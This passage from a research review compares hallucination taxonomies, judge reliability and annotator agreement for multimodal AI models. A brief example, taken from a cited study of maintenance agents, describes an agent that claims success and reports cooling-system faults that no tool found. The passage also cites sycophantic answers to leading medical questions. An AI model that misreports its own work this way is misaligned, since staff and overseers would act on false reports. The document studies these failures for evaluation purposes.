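The rows have different baselines. In a choice between two answers, guessing would agree with people half the time, so GPT-4o, with 57% agreement, achieved only 14% of the possible improvement over guessing ((57 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50)). TruthfulJudge achieved 77%. For HalluHard's judge, the baseline depends on how many claims were supported by their sources. If 80% were, a judge that approved every claim would agree with people 80% of the time.

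GPT-4o did much worse with images than HalluHard's judge did with text, but the comparison isn't fair because the judges were different models, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Fang and colleagues chose misleading pictures. A fair comparison would give the same judge matched answers about a photograph and about a written description of it. TruthfulJudge's result shows that a judge can do well with images after suitable training, at least on the kind of material it was trained for. However, TruthfulJudge's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points.

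An unreliable judge adds noise and can also bias the results. Suppose a text model and an image-to-text model both hallucinate in 10% of their answers. The judge of the text answers is right 95% of the time, whether or not an answer contains a hallucination, and the judge of the image answers is right 80% of the time.

reported rate = hallucinations caught + sound answers wrongly marked as hallucinations

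Text: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 5% = 14%

Images: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

The image-to-text model would seem to hallucinate almost twice as often, although the true rates are equal. If the true rates were both 90% instead, the same judges would report 86% and 74%, and the image-to-text model would seem better. Correcting for this requires knowing how often each judge misses hallucinations and how often it wrongly reports them, and neither rate can be worked out from a single agreement figure.

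Tests of image generation depend even more on the judge, because it has to examine the picture itself, as TrustGen's does. Kelly and colleagues left image generation out of their exam so that they could grade answers objectively. Questions with short, fixed answers are easier to grade, but they can't measure how many objects a model would invent in a long description.

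## What a single taxonomy for all modalities would need

The results of these tests would be hard to combine even if they all scored answers in the same way, because researchers give the same error different names. Suppose a model claims that a cup is on a table when it is on the floor. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a nearly identical example an attribute error. It is a relation error under Park and colleagues' definitions and a scene-level error under Chen and colleagues' definitions.

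### The misplaced cup

| Scheme | Label | Definition behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Attribute (spatial) | A wrong position or spatial relationship is a wrong attribute of an object |
| Park and colleagues | Relation | A wrong interaction between two objects, including their relative position |
| Chen and colleagues | Scene-level | Wrong information about how objects relate, or about the event or setting |

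Park and colleagues classify an error by how many objects the phrase mentions. An error in "door to the left of the image" concerns an attribute because the phrase mentions one object, while an error in "mirror above the sink" concerns a relation because it mentions two. Chen and colleagues classify errors by scale. Their object level covers what is in the picture, their attribute level covers details within one object, and their scene level covers the setting and all relations between objects.

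The definitions used by Zhou and colleagues don't resolve this even within their own scheme. Their scheme also has a category for made-up relationships between objects, such as a giraffe described as eating leaves from a tree that is far away. A cup and a table are also two objects, so two careful annotators could follow the same guide and choose different labels.

The scheme in *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth label. It classes a single object's wrong position as a perception error, but a wrong spatial relation between objects as a reasoning error, along with faulty logic and arithmetic. For video, *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same label as Park and colleagues, and counts it as a relation error when a bowl under the table is described as being on it.

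Existing schemes also disagree about misidentified objects and miscounting. If a model calls a cat a dog, Zhou and colleagues classify this as an attribute error, while Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues would classify it as an object error. Other schemes put miscounting under object or attribute, but *ZINA* (2025), a method for detecting and correcting hallucinations in captions, gives it a separate category. Its designers added the category after finding many wrong numbers in a trial with 200 samples.

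Such choices can change a model's apparent weakness. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built has about 600 attribute questions, including at least 100 on spatial errors, and about 200 relation questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 spatial questions wrong, 50 of the other 500 attribute questions and 40 of the 200 relation questions:

| Where the spatial questions go | Attribute errors | Relation errors |
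|---|---|---|
| Under attribute | 110/600 = 18% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Under relation | 50/500 = 10% | 100/300 = 33% |

The model seems about equally weak in both areas in the first row, but it seems to have a serious problem with relations in the second, even though its answers are the same.

### Seven requirements

A taxonomy for text, images, audio and video would need to do the following:

1. Name the reference, and state which source takes priority in a conflict. Otherwise nobody can tell whether "Paris" is the right answer when a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The taxonomy should also record whether the reference contradicts a claim or is merely silent about it, since tests disagree on whether silence is enough to make a claim a hallucination.
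2. Record the error separately from what provoked it. Zhou and colleagues put three inventions of disease on a healthy scan in three places. Reporting inflammation is an error of existence, reporting acute bleeding is an error of attribute, and answering "yes" to "Is the cancer in this scan very serious?" is sycophancy. A separate entry for the trigger would keep the three together and still show that one of them followed a leading question.
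3. Record the harm separately from both. Confusing left and right hardly matters for a kettle, but it matters a great deal for a kidney that a surgeon is about to remove.
4. State which modality is the input and which is the output. A caption that leaves out the kettle is incomplete, while a generated picture without the kettle fails to follow a prompt that asked for one.
5. Give missing input its own place. Researchers dispute whether describing a photograph that nobody supplied is hallucination, deception or a failure to abstain, but on any of these readings the absence of the photograph is the main fact about the case.
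6. Share broad categories across modalities and put specific ones beneath them. A wrong colour and a wrong timbre (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute) are both wrong attributes, but only sounds have timbre.
7. Show that people who work independently choose the same labels. Without such a check, a difference between two models could come from the annotators.

A text taxonomy from 2023 already records separately whether the prompt was factually correct, what kind of error the answer contains and how severe the error is, from "mild" to "alarming". *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) used it to study how AI tools answer questions about documents. However, the severity scale measures how far an answer is from the truth, not how much harm it could cause. A slightly wrong dose in an otherwise correct answer might count as mild and still injure a patient.

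### Grading harm

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, grade harm in a medical setting. They gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked them to describe the findings, answer yes-or-no questions, and suggest possible diagnoses. They sorted the errors into eight types, including invented findings, omissions, wrong locations and faulty reasoning. They graded each error 1 if it had no clinical impact, 2 if it would lead to unnecessary follow-up, and 3 if it would lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding.

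An invented finding can receive any of the three grades. Reporting a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray gets a 3, because a doctor might insert a chest tube. Type and harm aren't fully separate, however, because a wrong location never gets less than a 2 and an exaggerated finding never gets more than a 2.

The grades can change which of two models looks worse. A program that matches keywords against the known findings detected errors in 71.2% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 67.1% of those from LLaVA-NeXT. But 43.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers had at least one grade 3 error, compared with 74.7% of LLaVA-NeXT's. Part of this difference may come from the grader, because the main judge model was also a Gemini.

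Wang and Li report that the judge's grades were within one point of human grades 97.1% of the time. This is a weak check on a three-point scale, because two people picking grades at random would be within one point of each other in seven cases out of nine (78%).

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) categorizes hallucinations by severity. Its "catastrophic" class includes naming the wrong organ and inventing a lesion on a normal image. A hospital might find that convenient, but a developer can't tell from the label what the model got wrong.

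Zhou and colleagues attach a risk level from 1 to 5 to each question, then weight the hallucination rate by it:

weighted rate = total risk of questions with a hallucination ÷ total risk of all questions

Suppose a test has two questions, one about the colour of a car (risk 1) and one about the size of a tumour (risk 5). A model that hallucinates only about the car scores 1/6, or 17%, and one that hallucinates only about the tumour scores 5/6, or 83%. The unweighted rate is 50% for both. But because the risk is assigned to the question, a yes-or-no measure of hallucination penalises overstating the tumour by a millimetre as much as missing it altogether. Wang and Li's approach avoids this by grading the error itself.

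### Do annotators agree?

Suppose two annotators label 100 claims as hallucinations or not, and agree on 80. If each of them uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a multilingual dataset of hallucinations in text, follows a common convention of calling values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial".

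Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In the X-ray study, two judge models agreed on 97.4% of the answers they both assessed, yet kappa was only 0.515. Both judges found errors in nearly every answer, so they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance.

When Wang and Li compared the main judge with people on 210 answers, kappa was 0.15. They attribute this to the small number of answers without errors, which explains part of it, but the judge also flagged 34 of the 38 answers that people found free of hallucination. Its F1 was 0.907, while a judge that flagged every answer would score 0.90. For five of the six models, the figures for severe errors depend on this judge, so they are probably too high.

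Annotators generally agree more on whether an answer contains a hallucination than on what type it is. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic question-answering dataset, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its specific type. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) found a larger drop when it compared a judge model with people on 224 runs of AI agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. The judge and the people agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination 78.6% of the time, but they chose exactly the same types in only 58.2% of the 141 runs that both flagged. Nearly half of the runs with a hallucination contained more than one type, so a taxonomy also has to allow several labels per answer.

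The scheme with 12 types that Jin and colleagues use does worse than its published figures suggest. Three annotators each checked the labels on 100 answers and accepted 80, 80 and 76 of them. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time. For the two who each accepted 80, we would expect agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, so kappa is

(0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

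For the other two pairs it is 0.24 and 0.01. Jin and colleagues emphasise that at least two of the three annotators accepted 86 of the 100, but the same figures imply that all three accepted only 54. They report that the annotators usually agreed on whether there was a hallucination but differed on its type, such as whether a wrong number was a misread value or a calculation error. Checking an existing label is also easier than choosing one from a list of 12.

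*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence across modalities. Three annotators judged whether claims were hallucinations, and their agreement (multi-rater kappa) was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that annotators can tell the types of hallucination apart. Yang and colleagues also removed about 24% of the samples because the annotators disagreed, so the benchmark contains fewer hard cases than real use would.

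*MMMMM* (2026) tested a taxonomy of false and misleading posts more fully, measuring both how often annotators agreed and how often they could find a suitable label. Its two annotators labelled only one and three of 100 posts "other", but agreed on the specific mechanism in just 56.8% of cases. Both had helped write the taxonomy, so newcomers might agree less often. A taxonomy of hallucinations would need the same two measurements for each modality, using annotators who did not design it.

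### The existing proposals

| Requirement | Chen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Input or world knowledge, without a priority rule | Evidence for each question | Yes, with a priority rule | The input |
| Error apart from trigger | Has no entry for the trigger | Mixes the two | Has no entry for the trigger | Has no entry for the trigger |
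| Harm | No | Risk level for each question | No | No |
| Input and output | Images and text, in both directions | Image to text | Any, if the test states what the model sees | Text to and from images, video and audio |
| Missing input | No | No | Possible to describe, but no category | No |
| Shared and specific categories | Three shared levels, for images only | Nine kinds, for images only | No kinds of error | Four shared types, with none beneath |
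| Agreement | No test | Second check of labels | Software can compute some labels | Tested for presence, not for type |

The three levels that Chen and colleagues propose have the advantage of applying to both image description and image generation. Describing apples as peaches and drawing pears when the prompt asked for peaches are both object-level errors. Chen and colleagues also separate faithfulness from factuality, but don't settle which takes priority when the input conflicts with world knowledge.

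Zhou and colleagues divide hallucinations into errors about objects, instructions and knowledge. Object and knowledge errors depend on the reference, while instruction errors depend largely on the request. These include sycophancy and failure to refuse, such as answering "7" when asked for the last digit of pi, which has none. The request is worth recording because, in their tests, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of questions about whether objects exist and 85.5% of questions it should have refused.

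Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that a user can observe. The "world" can be a document, a database or the state of a computer program. In one of their examples, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports that it will click "Submit", it hallucinates, because the page is the reference and has no such button. An agent that sees the page correctly but chooses the wrong button makes a planning error.

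This definition does the most to meet the first requirement. It also lets software compute whether a claim about an artificial world is true. Given a chess position, for example, a program can check whether White can capture Black's queen in one move, without needing annotators to agree. But real photographs don't come with a complete list of facts, and even in chess someone has to decide how to split a long answer into claims.

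The definition also depends partly on what caused an error. The formal version depends only on whether claims are false, but Liu and colleagues also exclude errors that arise when a model knows it is uncertain and answers confidently because training rewarded that. A made-up birthday could be such an error, but an annotator can't tell from the answer alone. The formal version is easier to apply because the annotator only has to check the claim.

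It also does not distinguish an invented cup from a misplaced one, since both are false. Liu and colleagues specify what to check against, while Chen and colleagues describe what is wrong, so the two complement each other.

Yang and colleagues' taxonomy covers the most modalities and divides hallucinations into object, attribute, relation and event types. But the last two overlap, because "relation" includes wrong relationships in time and "event" includes events in the wrong order. If a woman fills a kettle and then takes a cup, and a model reports the reverse order, the error could receive either label.

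### Five hard cases

A taxonomy that met all seven requirements might record difficult cases like this:

| Case | Input and output | Reference | Error | Trigger | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how serious the cancer on a healthy scan is, and the model answers "very serious" | Image and text to text | The scan contradicts the answer | Invented finding | False premise | High |
| A tool that looks for faults in a cooling system returns nothing, and an agent reports faults | Tool output to text | Missing | Invented event | Tool failure | Depends on what staff do next |
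| A woman in a video sits down, and the model reports that she stands up | Video to text | The picture contradicts the answer | Reversed event | None | Low |
| A model reports a splash that is not on the soundtrack | Video and audio to text | The soundtrack contradicts the answer | Invented sound | The picture | Low |
| A generated kitchen contains a toaster that the prompt never mentioned | Text to image | The prompt is silent | None | None | None |

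The cancer case would now appear next to other invented findings, and researchers interested in sycophancy could still find it by its trigger.

The cooling system example comes from *Beyond Final Answers*, which gives the agent's report two labels. The procedural label applies because the agent claimed success without a valid result, and the factual label because it asserted a fault that no tool had found. Recording the reference as missing accounts for both labels without ruling out a real fault. Someone who read only the final report would have no reason to doubt it.

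*Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) would classify the error about the woman in the video as a distortion if she moves between sitting and standing and the model gets the movement wrong, and as a fabrication if she never moves. These could serve as video-specific categories under the shared category of events. But the survey's definition of fabrication also requires that the claim come from statistical habits or from something other than the picture, and an annotator can't observe where a claim came from.

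The same survey would misjudge some correct answers about sound because it checks claims against visual evidence. It counts an answer as fabrication when the model follows the soundtrack and contradicts or goes beyond the picture. That makes sense for questions about the picture, but a model asked about the sound would fail for correctly reporting a dog barking off-screen. Naming the soundtrack as the reference solves this and also makes the splash a clear error.

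The toaster is the only one of the five that shouldn't count as an error, but it would count under the formal definition in *OmniHallu*, which treats an output as hallucinated if it contains anything the input does not support. The floor and the ceiling would count too if the prompt left them out. In practice, Yang and colleagues use a more sensible test. They take the claims from the prompt and check whether the picture, video or sound fulfils them, so they would never look for a toaster.

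### Would a single scheme hide real differences?

Some researchers see no need for a single scheme because each field already has its own measures and remedies. Teams working on summaries compare them with their sources, while teams building agents check whether each action is possible. A shared scheme might also hide what matters most in a given modality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their four types compress such details. Errors about events in video could involve the wrong order, a missing action or a wrong cause, and errors about audio could come from confusing two overlapping sounds or mishearing the timbre of one.

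Speech fits even less well. When a speech-to-text model adds a sentence during a pause, the sentence isn't an object, an attribute or a relation, and calling it an event would hide that the model attributed words to a real person. The audio samples in *OmniHallu* are sounds with descriptions, not transcripts, so this problem doesn't arise there. A general taxonomy would have to cover it, probably with a category for invented speech.

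Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework helps explain why a remedy works in one setting and fails in another. Letting a model look up documents greatly reduces errors on factual questions, because the reference consists of documents. It does little for a model that runs code, where the reference is the current state of the program. They also point out that a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about facts, which seems contradictory only if both results are given the same label without specifying the reference for each.

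The results from *OmniHallu* partly support this reply. In all three modalities, object errors were the easiest to detect and relation errors the hardest, a pattern that separate schemes could not have shown. The shared types also didn't hide differences between modalities. When Yang and colleagues examined 50 of their detection system's mistakes on each task, they found that it mostly overlooked small or partly hidden objects in images, confused the order of events in video, and failed to separate overlapping sounds in audio.

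Shared labels can lead people to compare or average scores that measure different things. The detection system scored 83% on descriptions of images and 74% on descriptions of sounds, but the models that checked images were far larger than those that checked sounds, so the gap doesn't show that hallucinations about sound are harder to detect. The hallucination rates for generated pictures, video and sound (48% of samples) and for descriptions (39%) aren't directly comparable either, because omissions count as hallucinations only in the generated media and different models produced the two groups.

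More entries would also lengthen annotation, which already took reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* 8 to 12 minutes per run. But much of the information is the same for every item in a test. POPE, for example, could state once that the input is a photograph and a question, the output is text, the reference is a set of object labels, and the questions contain no false premise. Annotators would then have to judge only the error itself and, where it matters, the harm.
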